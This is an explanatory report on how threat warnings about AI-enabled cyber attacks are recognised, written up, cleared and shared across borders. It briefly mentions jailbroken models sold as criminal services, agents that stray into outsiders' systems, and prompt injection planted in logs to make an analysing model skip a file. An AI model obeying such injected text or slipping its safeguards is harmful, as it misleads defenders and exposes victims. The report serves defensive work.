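# International Sharing of Threat Intelligence on AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents

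## What a threat warning is, who passes it on, and where AI enters

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure that helps others detect or prevent an attack. Companies, governments and technical teams have exchanged it across borders since around 1990, because attackers who break into a firm in one country often use the same methods on similar firms elsewhere. Attackers now also use AI models to research targets, write malicious code and run parts of an intrusion, and the companies that offer those models can sometimes see them doing so. A warning about such an incident has to pass through several organisations, most of them older than the technology, before anyone in another country can use it.

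### The basic terms

Suppose the bookkeeper of a small building firm opens an emailed invoice. The file exploits a flaw in the firm's word processor to install a hidden program, which connects to a server the attacker controls and waits for commands. Over the next week the attacker collects passwords, gets into the payroll computer and redirects the month's wages.

The flaw in the word processor is a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the maker did not intend. The maker's correction is a patch. If attackers exploit the flaw before the maker knows of it or has a patch ready, it is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. A patch protects only those who install it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described intruders who got into several computer systems through a known vulnerability. In one case the maker had not supplied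 a patch, and in another the patch had arrived but nobody had installed it.

The fake invoice also leaves indicators of compromise, which are traces that a defender can search for: the email's subject line, the server's address and the file's hash (a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it). The attacker's way of working, from the invoice through the stolen passwords to the payroll machine, is known as tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats the three words as levels of detail, with tactics the most general and procedures the most specific. It also keeps the term "threat intelligence" for material that someone has analysed and put in context, and calls everything else "threat information". Many people use "threat intelligence"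 for both.

### Three kinds of warning

A tactical warning lists indicators, such as an address to block immediately or the hash of a file to quarantine. It is short, takes little skill to use, and can be applied automatically by security software. It also goes out of date as attackers change their indicators. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the "pyramid of pain", which ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom, since a trivial edit to the file produces a new hash. Server addresses and domain names are somewhat harder to replace. Tools and TTPs are at the top, because changing them can mean devising a whole new attack.

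A behavioural warning describes that upper part. For example, defenders might look for a document that starts a hidden program, followed by a login to payroll from a machine that has never used it before. Such a warning stays useful for longer, but working out the pattern takes intensive effort. The difference shows in the holdings of AlienVault, an open community for threat data, which in January 2023 included about 5.5 million file hashes and some 27,000 families of malicious software, but only 631 groups, meaning distinct combinations of TTPs.

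AI probably makes tactical warnings go stale faster. Criminal and state-affiliated groups are trying to use models to generate disguised malware as they go, according to *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper from the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that convenes governments and companies. If every victim receives a different file, the hash of one victim's file protects nobody else. Paine and colleagues nonetheless advise against giving up on fragile indicators. Attackers do not always change them, and a defender can check a late-arriving indicator against old logs to find out whether an intrusion has already happened.

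Published warnings often combine the two kinds. Paine and colleagues give the example of APT33, a group that industry analysts consider state-sponsored, which has mainly targeted the US and Saudi Arabia. Companies and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compiled a list of nine hashes and email subject lines, five server addresses and seven domain names, and sent it to public and private organisations. In November 2021, a joint advisory from US, Australian and British agencies described the group's TTPs at length and added eight more hashes and three addresses.

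A strategic warning describes a capability that is coming, and contains nothing to block or search for. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network without human help in three of ten attempts. The Paris Peace Forum points out that the test network had no live defenders, so the result shows that a model can take over weakly defended systems, but not how it would perform against hardened ones. A hospital can use this warning to decide which old systems to replace first.

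### Three kinds of incident

AI first enters at the victim's end, in an AI-enabled attack, meaning one in which a model did a material part of the work. The Paris Peace Forum distinguishes assistive use, where a person directs every step and the model drafts a phishing email or a script, from agentic use, where the model chains tasks and operates tools with partial autonomy. Fully autonomous attacks remained uncommon outside the laboratory as of July 2026. All of these can look much alike to the victim. Firms that guard networks see traffic, and firms that guard individual machines see files and processes, but neither sees what the attacker typed into a model. A defender in the middle of an intrusion also has little reason to ask whether AI was used, since the immediate job is to contain the intrusion. The building firm's warning could therefore be accurate and useful without mentioning AI.

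Model misuse is malicious use of a model as seen by the company running it. An AI developer can observe prompts, attempts to get around safeguards and patterns of automated abuse, sometimes before any harm has occurred, but it usually cannot see whether an attempt worked, or on whom. An AI-enabled attack and a case of model misuse are thus often the same event, seen by the victim and the developer respectively, and a complete warning would need information from both. The developer does not always have that information. Once a company publishes a model's parameters for anyone to run (an open-weight model), it loses sight of almost all later use. Some use of commercial models is also obscured by a grey market of resellers, who pool fraudulently opened accounts and sell anonymous access.

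The remaining kind has no intentional attacker. An AI agent, meaning a model that can operate software and take a series of actions on its own, enters outsiders' systems by accident. A company might set an agent to test its own network, and the agent might follow a connection into a supplier's. The Paris Peace Forum treats this as a problem of control, separate from misuse. It says an autonomous system may depart from its intended behaviour in ways that neither its developer nor its operator foresaw, which makes responsibility for the harm harder to assign. Warning others is awkward because whoever ran the agent holds the best evidence and may also be liable for the damage. Accidental intrusions are older than AI agents. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, reports that Robert Morris, the graduate student whose program brought much of the internet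 to a halt in 1988, had meant to run an innocuous experiment.

### The six steps of a warning

Whichever kind of incident sets it off, a warning has to go through six steps before it protects anyone.

1. Recognise: someone notices the intrusion or the misuse and works out what it is.
2. Write up: they describe it so that a stranger can use the description, with enough context to judge it. A bare server address, with no word on what it did or when anyone last saw it, is of little use.
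3. Clear: lawyers, executives or, for government material, security officials decide what may leave the building and who may see it.
4. Send: the warning goes to a partner, a response team or the public.
5. Receive: it reaches someone who has the tools and staff to handle it, and who checks that it is correct and relevant.
6. Act: the recipient blocks the address, installs the patch or searches the logs.

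Paine and colleagues describe a similar life cycle for indicators, from discovery through sharing to removal, but without a separate stage for permission. Sharing across borders needs that stage because secrecy rules and national laws apply there. The warning delay runs from the first detection of an attack until a recipient elsewhere has acted on the warning, so a hold-up at any step lengthens it. Johnson and colleagues note that common data formats can bring sending and receiving close to machine speed. These formats do not shorten a legal review or the time an analyst needs to understand a new method.

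Several kinds of body carry warnings between countries:

- National response teams handle computer security incidents for a whole country. The usual names are CSIRT and CERT, and GPPi's *CSIRT Basics for Policy-Makers* (2015) relays a common comparison with "digital fire brigades".
- FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is the global association through which such teams meet and exchange information.
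- The CSIRTs Network connects the national response teams of the European Union for technical exchange.
- EU-CyCLONe connects the national authorities that manage large cyber crises in the EU at the operational level.
- The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
- NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, exchanges cyber threat information among its members.
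- Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs, let the firms of one sector, such as banking, exchange threat information with their peers.
- AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, detect misuse of their own models and decide what to tell others about it.

### Why response teams grew up apart from intelligence services

The response teams trace their origin to the first week of November 1988. At 5 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November, Cornell University detected a program that was copying itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It was Morris's worm, a type of program that spreads without anyone's help. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989) estimated that it infected up to 6,000 machines within hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case* reported that some researchers at the time thought the true number was below 1,000.

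Warnings about the worm and fixes for it spread slowly. According to the chronology in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), a warning sent from Harvard at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. The worm had clogged the network that carried the message. By then, MIT's programmers had found the worm themselves and had just finished taking its code apart. The University of California, Berkeley, posted a first fix at 6 a.m. Eastern on Thursday, but Los Alamos National Laboratory had no copy until that evening. Its staff then struggled to establish who had written the fix and whether it was reliable.

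Most of the people who stopped the worm were university researchers who knew one another. The National Computer Security Center, part of the US signals intelligence service, the National Security Agency (NSA), credited this "old boy network" of computer scientists rather than government personnel. It advised the government to maintain relations with the group, whose trust it would need. Within days, the Center's officials strained that trust by asking Purdue University to remove copies of the worm and partly decoded versions from a file that others could open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue, thought the attempt to control the information was "a losing battle", since hundreds of copies were already out. Bellovin (1988), in a post to an online forum on computer risks, complained that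 when a contact at a university hesitated, the NSA went straight to the university's president. The agency had some reason for caution, since GAO later found that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, but the researchers had stopped the worm by sharing its code.

There was also a legal reason to house the new work separately. A US statute made NIST responsible for the security of unclassified systems and the NSA for that of classified ones, and the worm had spread on unclassified networks. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) proposed a national coordination centre under both agencies, mainly for unclassified matters. It modelled the centre on a team that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was already setting up at Carnegie Mellon University. That team, the CERT Coordination Center, received its first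 call on the night of 6 December 1988. William Scherlis, one of the two DARPA scientists who had led the response to the worm, recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security* that the two of them wanted a place where institutions could safely share what they might not want to make public. They expected many such teams to follow, because "nobody would trust" a single one enough.

Other teams followed, but at first they coordinated poorly. In October 1989 a second worm, known as WANK, infected computers around the world. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their analyses kept them from seeing that they all had the same program. In 1990 eleven teams formed the association that soon became FIRST. A new team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee, a formal substitute for personal acquaintance.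 Cross-border cases drew in more countries. After two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, NASA alerted the Carnegie Mellon team and the Danish computing centre responsible for the network. The centre identified the hackers with help from the Carnegie Mellon team and the Danish police, and its network then formed its own response team in 1991. Growth was slower elsewhere. Slayton and Clarke date the first South American members of FIRST to 2002 and the first African members to 2010. By 2025 FIRST had more than 800 affiliated teams, according to *Computer Emergency Response Teams in 2026* (2026) by AUSCERT, one of the oldest of those teams.

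The separation from intelligence services was never complete. The Pentagon paid for the first team, intelligence agencies attended the first workshop in 1989, and nine of the eleven founding members of FIRST's predecessor were US government agencies. The community differed mainly in how it worked. It shared unclassified material, its technical staff dealt directly with each other, and its members vouched for one another. Its ties to governments have since grown closer. New America's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* describes how some national response teams now sit inside ministries, police forces or intelligence agencies. A team that sends a server address to its counterpart abroad may therefore be sending it to an intelligence service, and some practitioners fear that these arrangements politicise the work and weaken trust. *Strengthening National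 CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces many difficulties in exchange between national teams to the way each state has set up its own.

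## Recognising AI use in an attack and writing it up for others

The people who first notice an AI-enabled attack usually have only part of the evidence. Whoever writes the warning has to turn that part into a record that a stranger in another country can use, without exposing the victim. Most of this work is still manual.

### Three partial views of one attack

The Paris Peace Forum describes the vantage points of the AI developer, the network security provider and the endpoint vendor, whose software runs on laptops and servers. The developer sees prompts, including attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards (jailbreaks), and can have extensive records. To test how well the security community's frameworks hold up against AI-enabled attacks, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Davison,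 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*).

The network provider can see in its traffic when malicious files are delivered and when the intruder moves from one machine to the next. The endpoint vendor's records of files and processes show this too, along with what data the intruder accessed. These records provide the most direct evidence of the harm but the least direct evidence of the prompts.

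The three sets of records are hard to combine because they have different formats and time scales, fall under different legal and secrecy rules, and share no common vocabulary. A developer typically organizes its records by account, a network provider by address, and an endpoint vendor by machine. Investigators can link two sets to the same attack only if some detail appears in both, such as a server address that the attacker typed into a prompt and that later appears in the victim's traffic. Even then, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model made a phishing email more convincing or an exploit quicker to write.

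Security companies can occasionally see attackers' prompts. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes how Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, collected prompt logs from attackers' own machines, which were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. This requires access to data on the attacker's computer, which security software on a victim's computer does not provide.

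The developer of an open-weight model can at best make rough inferences after the fact about how it was used. The Paris Peace Forum says malicious activity is moving towards these models. Criminals also sell ready-made services, such as WormGPT 4. These are typically built on a jailbroken commercial model or a modified open-weight one. The misuse counts that AI developers publish therefore leave out an unknown and probably growing share of misuse, and a fall in those counts could mean only that attackers have moved to other models or services.

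### The missing label, and who needs it

There is no agreed standard for flagging a cyber incident as AI-related and no common system for tracking such incidents over time, partly because each observer has different evidence. There is also no settled threshold for how much AI use makes an incident AI-related. Criminals' use of AI ranges from having a chatbot correct the grammar of a phishing email to letting an agent run half the intrusion.

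This makes the available statistics hard to interpret. The Paris Peace Forum reports in a white paper that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89 per cent in 2025, based on industry data on more than 250 attacker groups. Without a shared criterion for "AI-enabled", another company's figure could differ because its analysts defined the term differently. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, says in the same white paper that AI is often one factor within a larger criminal scheme, which makes trends difficult to compare across countries.

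The label matters much less to the defender. Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already face, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). A stolen password still has to be reset, whether or not AI was used to steal it. Defenders do have to prepare for faster attacks, but they can see that an intruder is moving fast without knowing whether AI is the reason. In the fastest intrusions in a set of more than 750 serious incidents, the median time from first access to data theft was 72 minutes, roughly four times faster than a year earlier.

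Labelling an attack as AI-enabled is useful to AI developers and governments. A developer that learns its model was used can look for the attacker's account, close it and repair the safeguard that failed. Governments need to know how much AI adds to attackers' abilities before they can decide how to respond. An analyst who has evidence of AI use should therefore record it, but delaying a warning in order to look for such evidence would help almost none of the warning's recipients.

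### INTAiC's yearly index

The Paris Peace Forum set up the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace (INTAiC) to bring the three views together. CyberScoop's *French nonprofit starts global intelligence and research hub for AI cyber threats* lists Microsoft, Orange Cyberdefense and the Cyber Threat Alliance among INTAiC's members, and an international "quick-response coalition" among its top goals.

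The Paris Peace Forum's white paper of July 2026 sets out a more modest plan for INTAiC. It would periodically combine findings that its partners have published or volunteered, rather than pass on threat intelligence live, and the partners would keep control of their own data. The main product is an AI-Cyber Threat Index, which INTAiC plans to update every year. The index is meant to combine developers' records of abuse, signs of AI use found on victims' systems, forecasts of which vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, prices on criminal markets, and anonymised reports of harm from sectors such as health.

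This is a strategic warning, which could help a ministry decide which sectors to protect first. The Paris Peace Forum promised the first edition of the index for its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November 2026. Web searches in early December found neither a copy nor any report of its release, although the Forum may have presented it to participants without publishing it.

### Turning evidence into a record

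Researchers have given little attention to how analysts write warnings. Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, sorted 123 academic papers on threat intelligence by the stage they address. They found 44 on collecting attack data and 71 on using intelligence that others had shared, but only 16 on producing it. Eight papers counted under two stages.

The researchers, from several US universities and the technology company Broadcom, then surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations who routinely produce and share threat intelligence. Fifteen used scripts to process logs and 13 analysed them by hand, while only three used large language models. The sample is small. The practitioners mainly reported four difficulties: protecting sensitive information (17 of 18), finding the relevant events in noisy logs (13), matching behaviour to standard catalogues (10) and converting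 the result into the right format (7).

Finally, they ran a pilot study on each of these tasks with three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2. Companies almost never release the raw evidence behind a published threat report, so the team produced its own. It ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that logs what a program does, and re-enacted five real intrusions on a small network. It used some of this material to tune the prompts and scored the models on the remaining 45 samples and four intrusions. Developers have released stronger models since, so the kinds of error these models made are probably a better guide than their exact scores.

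#### Extracting the indicators

The analyst starts by separating the attacker's traces from everything else the machine recorded. Attackers often misuse ordinary software, which makes this difficult. PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows, appears in many attacks, but its hash doesn't work as an indicator of an attack because the same file is on computers that have never been attacked.

Vasan and colleagues compared the models with two simple rules of the kind that standard extraction tools use:

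| Method | Correct indicators found (of 1,472) | False indicators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Report everything in the log | 1,472 | 15,019 |
| Report whatever the malware created or changed | 1,472 | 2,115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 |

The models reported far fewer false indicators, but missed roughly 70 to 75 per cent of the real ones. They found values that looked malicious but missed ordinary-looking ones, such as files the malware had altered inside a legitimate program's folder. The missed indicators may matter less than the percentages suggest, because many of the indicators were nearly identical file paths produced by a single behaviour.

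#### Mapping the behaviour

Next, the analyst describes what the attacker did in a vocabulary that other organisations share, usually ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker techniques maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Each technique has a number. For example, running commands through PowerShell is T1059.001, and exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system is T1190. Recipients can search for a number without interpreting the sender's prose. Analysts then add context, such as the flaw's official identifier and severity, and any overlap with a known group.

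The models did better here, finding between 186 and 227 of the 254 techniques in the sandbox evidence, compared with 37 for Sigma, a widely used open library of detection rules. They also named between 74 and 161 techniques that the evidence did not support. All three models missed masquerading, in which malware poses as something legitimate, although it occurred in 21 of the samples. The models had learned the catalogue well but were weaker at judging whether a particular log justified an entry.

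MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data or stealing the model. Analysts choose between ATT&CK and ATLAS based on the target. If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's ordinary network, the analyst uses ATT&CK, and T1190 means the same thing whether a person or a model carried out the exploit. The sender has to use a free-text description or their own label to record how much of the work the model did.

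#### Removing personal and victim data

The record must not reveal the victim or expose anyone's personal details, but it must keep the names of the attacker's machines, because the recipient needs them. A program that deletes every machine name would remove those too, so someone has to decide whether each name, account and address belongs to the victim or the attacker.

To test this, Vasan and colleagues inserted an invented victim's details into published incident reports. The scored reports contained 92 identifying values, such as names and email addresses, and ten phrases that described the victim's industry, size or region. When the prompt put privacy first, the models missed at most three of the 92 values, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 details that identified nobody. When the prompt put usefulness first, Claude Opus 4.8 missed eight values and GPT-5.5 missed ten, and every model left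 in at least half of the descriptive phrases. Those phrases can be enough to identify a victim in a small country or a narrow industry.

Better models would not entirely solve this. An internal address can identify the victim and also show the attacker's route through the network. Someone has to decide in advance whether protecting the victim's identity or preserving the route matters more, and Vasan and colleagues found no existing redaction research that provides a policy for this. An organisation that sends an unredacted report to an outside AI company for redaction has also already disclosed it. Victims can keep their evidence private by running an open-weight model such as GLM 5.2 on their own hardware, although attackers can use such models out of developers' sight in the same way.

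#### Encoding and distributing

The analyst then puts the findings into STIX, a standard machine-readable format for describing threats. A STIX file contains objects, such as an indicator, a technique or a piece of malware, and the links between them. The recipient can see from the links which hash identifies which program and what the attacker used that program for.

All three models wrote files that standard software could read and included every technique and indicator they were given. They also correctly classed 19 of 21 programs as either malware or a legitimate tool that the intruder misused. This distinction matters because a recipient can block malware at once, but its own administrators may be using the legitimate tool. The links were less reliable. The evidence supported 38 links, but the models asserted between 48 and 73, sometimes attaching one program's hash to another program.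 Software that checks only the format will not detect wrong links.

The finished file usually goes out through a sharing platform. Ten of the 18 practitioners used platforms such as MISP, open-source software for storing threat records and exchanging them with chosen partners. One incident may need several versions, such as a public report and a fuller STIX file for trusted partners. The STIX file carries a Traffic Light Protocol label that limits how far those partners may pass it on. Many findings are never shared. Vasan and colleagues cite a measurement in which 67 per cent of security vendors analysed threats but only 17 per cent shared intelligence.

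### Indicators for attacks on AI systems

An attack on an AI system can leave traces that the usual lists of indicators do not cover. For example, an attacker might upload a model with hidden malicious code to a public library and wait for companies to download it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews what a warning about such an attack could contain. Possible indicators include suspicious model parameters, unusual patterns in a training dataset and altered training scripts, as well as the familiar hashes and server addresses.

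One example comes from the security company ReversingLabs, which investigated malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The resulting indicators were four file hashes, the names of the two repositories that held the files, and one server address. Defenders can search for all of these with existing tools. But an attacker can avoid a match on an ordinary hash by changing one of a model's billions of parameters, and the model will behave much as before.

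Krawczyk and colleagues therefore suggest similarity hashes, which give similar files similar fingerprints. A defender would compute the fingerprint of a newly downloaded model, compare it with those of known malicious models, and inspect any close match. Malware analysts already use such hashes, including TLSH, but the hashes still need to be adapted to AI models and datasets. Accepting inexact matches also raises the risk of false alarms, particularly because many harmless models are modified copies of the same popular original.

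There is not yet much to compare a new incident against. Few cases of malicious model repositories have been documented. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but these range from car crashes to wrongful arrests, and contributors often leave blank the optional fields for the type of harm or the attacker's intent. Krawczyk and colleagues consider this database and ATLAS the most mature sources available.

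### An invented example

In the following made-up case, the lifetimes are rough estimates. At 2 a.m., an AI developer's monitoring system flags an account that is using a coding agent against private clinics. The agent scans the booking systems of a dozen clinics and finds an unpatched flaw in one. It writes a program to exploit the flaw, then a script to copy patient lists to a rented server. The developer closes the account at 6 a.m. Its logs run to thousands of lines and include the clinic's name, a receptionist's email address and several of the clinic's internal addresses. An analyst reduces them to this record:

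| Field | Entry | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Opened two days earlier with a throwaway email address | Hours |
| Server address | 203.0.113.24, which received copied files between 3 and 5 a.m. | Hours to days |
| Script | Hash of the file | Hours, if the agent rewrites it for each victim |
| Vulnerability | Named flaw in the booking software | Until clinics install the patch |
| Tooling | Public scanning tool, run by an agent that retries failed commands with small changes | Months |
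| Behaviour | Break-in through the booking page (T1190), PowerShell script (T1059.001), bulk copying of patient lists | Months or longer |
| AI use | A person chose the targets; the agent did the scanning and wrote the code | As long as analysts study such cases |

The attacker can open another account and rent another server the same morning, but cannot change the behaviour as quickly. If the record reaches a clinic abroad three days later, blocking the address probably won't stop anything. The clinic can still search its old logs for the address, patch the booking software and watch for the same sequence of events. In STIX, the analyst can put an expiry date on the address and the hash so that recipients do not keep blocking a server after somebody else has rented it.

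The record has no entry for the outcome because the developer does not know whether the patient lists reached the server in usable form. The clinic's endpoint vendor may know, but has no reason to connect the script with an AI developer. Removing the clinic's name makes the two sets of evidence even harder to match. The developer would have to contact the clinic separately to warn it and to find out what happened.

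### False and planted indicators

Recipients often load shared indicators straight into blocklists, so one mistake can spread to every organisation that trusts the sender. Vasan and colleagues therefore treat a false indicator as worse than a missing one. A missing indicator means one lost chance to detect an attack, while a false one sets off alarms or blocks a legitimate service wherever it is used. By this reasoning, a model that finds a quarter of the indicators and is usually right may be more useful than a rule that finds all of them but also flags thousands of harmless files.

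Lists of IP addresses linked to attacks can include doubtful entries. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce four addresses that the security company NSFOCUS connected with malicious models on Hugging Face. Two belonged to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea and were listed without attack dates. The other two belonged to a German hosting company, and the last attacks recorded from them were in December 2019 and October 2022. The attacker may have taken over the research machines, and the hosting company may have since rented its addresses to new customers. Blocking all four without further checks could cut off access to legitimate machines and provide little protection.

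An attacker could also plant indicators, for example by having malware contact the server of a hospital or a widely used software supplier so that analysts list the address and recipients block it. The attacker might also give the malware a few traits copied from another group to send investigators after the wrong suspect. When analysts use AI models to read logs, the attacker has written some of the text the model reads. That text could include instructions to the model, such as to ignore a certain file, a technique known as prompt injection.

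A recipient can catch many of these errors with a few checks. It can look up who owns an address and count how many of its own machines contact it on a normal day, since an address that many of them use routinely is unlikely to be the attacker's. It can look for a second report from a sender who did not copy the first. It can also set its tools to raise alerts for a day before they start blocking the address, although by then the attacker may have moved to another server. Each check is easier when the sender has stated what the address did and when. An experienced team can do this work in minutes, but a hospital with one IT administrator may have to either trust the sender or ignore the warning.

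## Clearing a warning for release: secrecy, source control and law

Before an organisation can release a finished record, someone has to decide who may read it. In an intelligence service, the main worry is that the warning will reveal how the service got its information. In a company, lawyers check the warning against privacy law, competition law and promises to customers. These checks are often justified, but each adds to the warning delay.

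### How governments mark secrets

The US government has three levels of classification, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, which reflect how much damage a leak could do to national security. A reader needs a clearance for the right level and a work-related reason to see the material. Further markings limit which of the cleared readers may have it:

- NOFORN ("no foreign nationals") keeps a report from other countries' officials, including those of close allies.
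- REL TO ("releasable to") lists the countries that may receive it. A report marked REL TO USA, AUS, GBR can go to Australia and the UK, but not to France.
- ORCON ("originator controlled") means that recipients need the originator's permission to pass the report on.

Originator control also applies between governments. If a British agency gives the US a finding on condition that it is not shared further, American analysts have to ask the agency before they use the finding to warn a response team in Brazil.

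### Tearlines

Agencies can get around some of these limits with a tearline, a sanitised version printed below the secret text so that, in principle, a reader could tear it off and pass it on. The US rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. A tearline gives the substance of a report without identifying sources or methods, at a lower classification where possible. It must be consistent with the original, so an agency cannot protect its source by changing the facts.

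In an invented example, the secret part might read: "A member of the group says it will attack clinics this week from 203.0.113.24." The tearline might read: "Attackers may use 203.0.113.24 against clinics this week. Block it and search your logs."

Threat reports, including those marked ORCON, should generally come with a tearline, though ODNI exempts some products, such as the president's daily brief. The author can leave out some categories of information, including counterintelligence and material that a foreign government supplied under restrictions. If a report has no tearline, or the tearline omits something useful, another agency can request one. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours for an urgent one. It must give reasons if it refuses, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency. Agency heads can take unresolved disputes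 to the Director of National Intelligence.

These rules are less helpful to recipients abroad. A request counts as urgent if there is an imminent threat to US persons or to the US, including its critical infrastructure. An attack on clinics in Portugal would not obviously qualify. A tearline released to a foreign government must also comply with a separate policy on disclosing intelligence abroad, and the directive sets no deadline for the review under that policy.

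### Unclassified indicators on secret systems

An agency usually needs to keep secret how it learned of an attacker's server address. The address itself is rarely secret, since it may appear in the logs of every network the attacker has touched. Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme run by the civilian US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sends indicators such as server addresses from machine to machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the programme can distribute an indicator that came from a classified operation if the indicator itself is unclassified.

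Someone must still move indicators, such as addresses, off the classified system. CyberScoop reported that officials at the US departments of Commerce, Justice and Defense told inspectors general they could not use some indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems, because their agencies had no means of transferring them. Justice officials also said they lacked the facility clearance needed to receive some information. ICOAST, the intelligence agencies' own tool for exchanging indicators, began operating at the Top Secret level in April 2017, and an unclassified version followed in January 2020.

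Over-classification makes it harder to clear a warning for release. An analyst may expose a source by marking a report too low, but will probably never hear about a hospital that went without a warning because a report was marked too high. ODNI tells originators to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls, but the originators, who have the most reason to be cautious, still decide what is appropriate.

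Other warnings are blocked because the people who need them lack security clearances. Officials at the US Department of Transportation told GAO that only infrastructure operators with cleared staff can attend certain agencies' classified briefings on cyber threats. An AI developer may likewise hold the logs that would identify an attacker's account, but employees without clearances cannot read the secret report that would give them reason to check. Analysts at a foreign response team may have clearances from their own government, but a NOFORN marking still excludes them.

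### What official reviews found

Official reviews disagree about how much harm this does. For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), auditors asked 14 federal agencies and seven other bodies, such as ISACs, what made sharing difficult. Thirteen of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information, and ten named a lack of timely sharing. All 14 agencies acknowledged that the problems they had identified were not fully resolved. In one case, the FBI briefed a nonfederal partner on a threat about five months after it was identified.

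The *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, is more favourable. It combines reviews by the inspectors general of seven departments and offices, covering 2021 and 2022. The inspectors general found that agencies had classified indicators properly and, with a partial exception for the Department of Commerce, had shared them promptly and adequately. They also thought that sharing had improved since the previous review, but listed remaining barriers.

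Both accounts could be accurate. The inspectors general mainly assessed whether agencies had met a particular law's requirements, while GAO also asked recipients what they had not received. A warning that never leaves a secret system is easy to miss in a review of the warnings that agencies shared. Neither review provides a typical delay in days, and the five-month case is a single example. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that CISA and other agencies had planned to make it easier to declassify and distribute the unclassified parts of indicators held on secret systems, but it doesn't measure whether they succeeded.

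### The case for secrecy, and the limits of sanitising

Some delays in releasing a warning are worth accepting because publication can expose its source. For example, an agency with secret access to a criminal group's attack server can see each new victim and warn them privately. If the agency publishes the server's address, defenders can block the server, but the group will probably move to another one and the agency will not see the next victims. The group may also work out how the agency got in. If the source is a person, exposure could put their life at risk.

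Sanitising works best when many people could have known the same fact. If an address has been used to attack 200 companies, a warning about it could have come from any of them. If a group of attackers rented a server yesterday and has not used it yet, a warning almost has to come from someone inside the group or with access to its systems. The agency could wait until the first attacks make other sources plausible, but then the first victims would get no warning. Sometimes it can find the server's address in a security company's data and release it from there.

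Information about an attacker's use of AI is particularly hard to sanitise. Few parties can see the prompts, so a warning that describes them greatly narrows down the possible sources. Clinics lose little if this detail is removed, but the AI developer may need it to find the attacker's account.

A sanitised warning is also harder to judge because the recipient cannot check the evidence behind it. ODNI requires agencies to rate the credibility of sources in some tearlines about domestic threats, using "potentially credible" when the agency has grounds for trusting the source and "undetermined" when it has too little information. The rating helps the recipient decide whether to act.

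### The Traffic Light Protocol

Companies and response teams mostly use a simpler system. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, now in version 2.0, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

| Label | Who may receive the warning |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
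| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The difference between the two AMBER labels matters to a national response team because FIRST counts the organisations the team serves as its clients. If an AI developer sends the Portuguese team a warning marked AMBER, the team can pass it to Portuguese hospitals that need it, but a warning marked AMBER+STRICT must stay within the team's own organisation. Under either label, the team needs the developer's explicit permission to forward the warning to its Spanish counterpart, unless that team is also a client. Permission may be delayed if the developer's staff are asleep. GREEN would usually avoid this problem, because its default community is everyone working in cyber defence.

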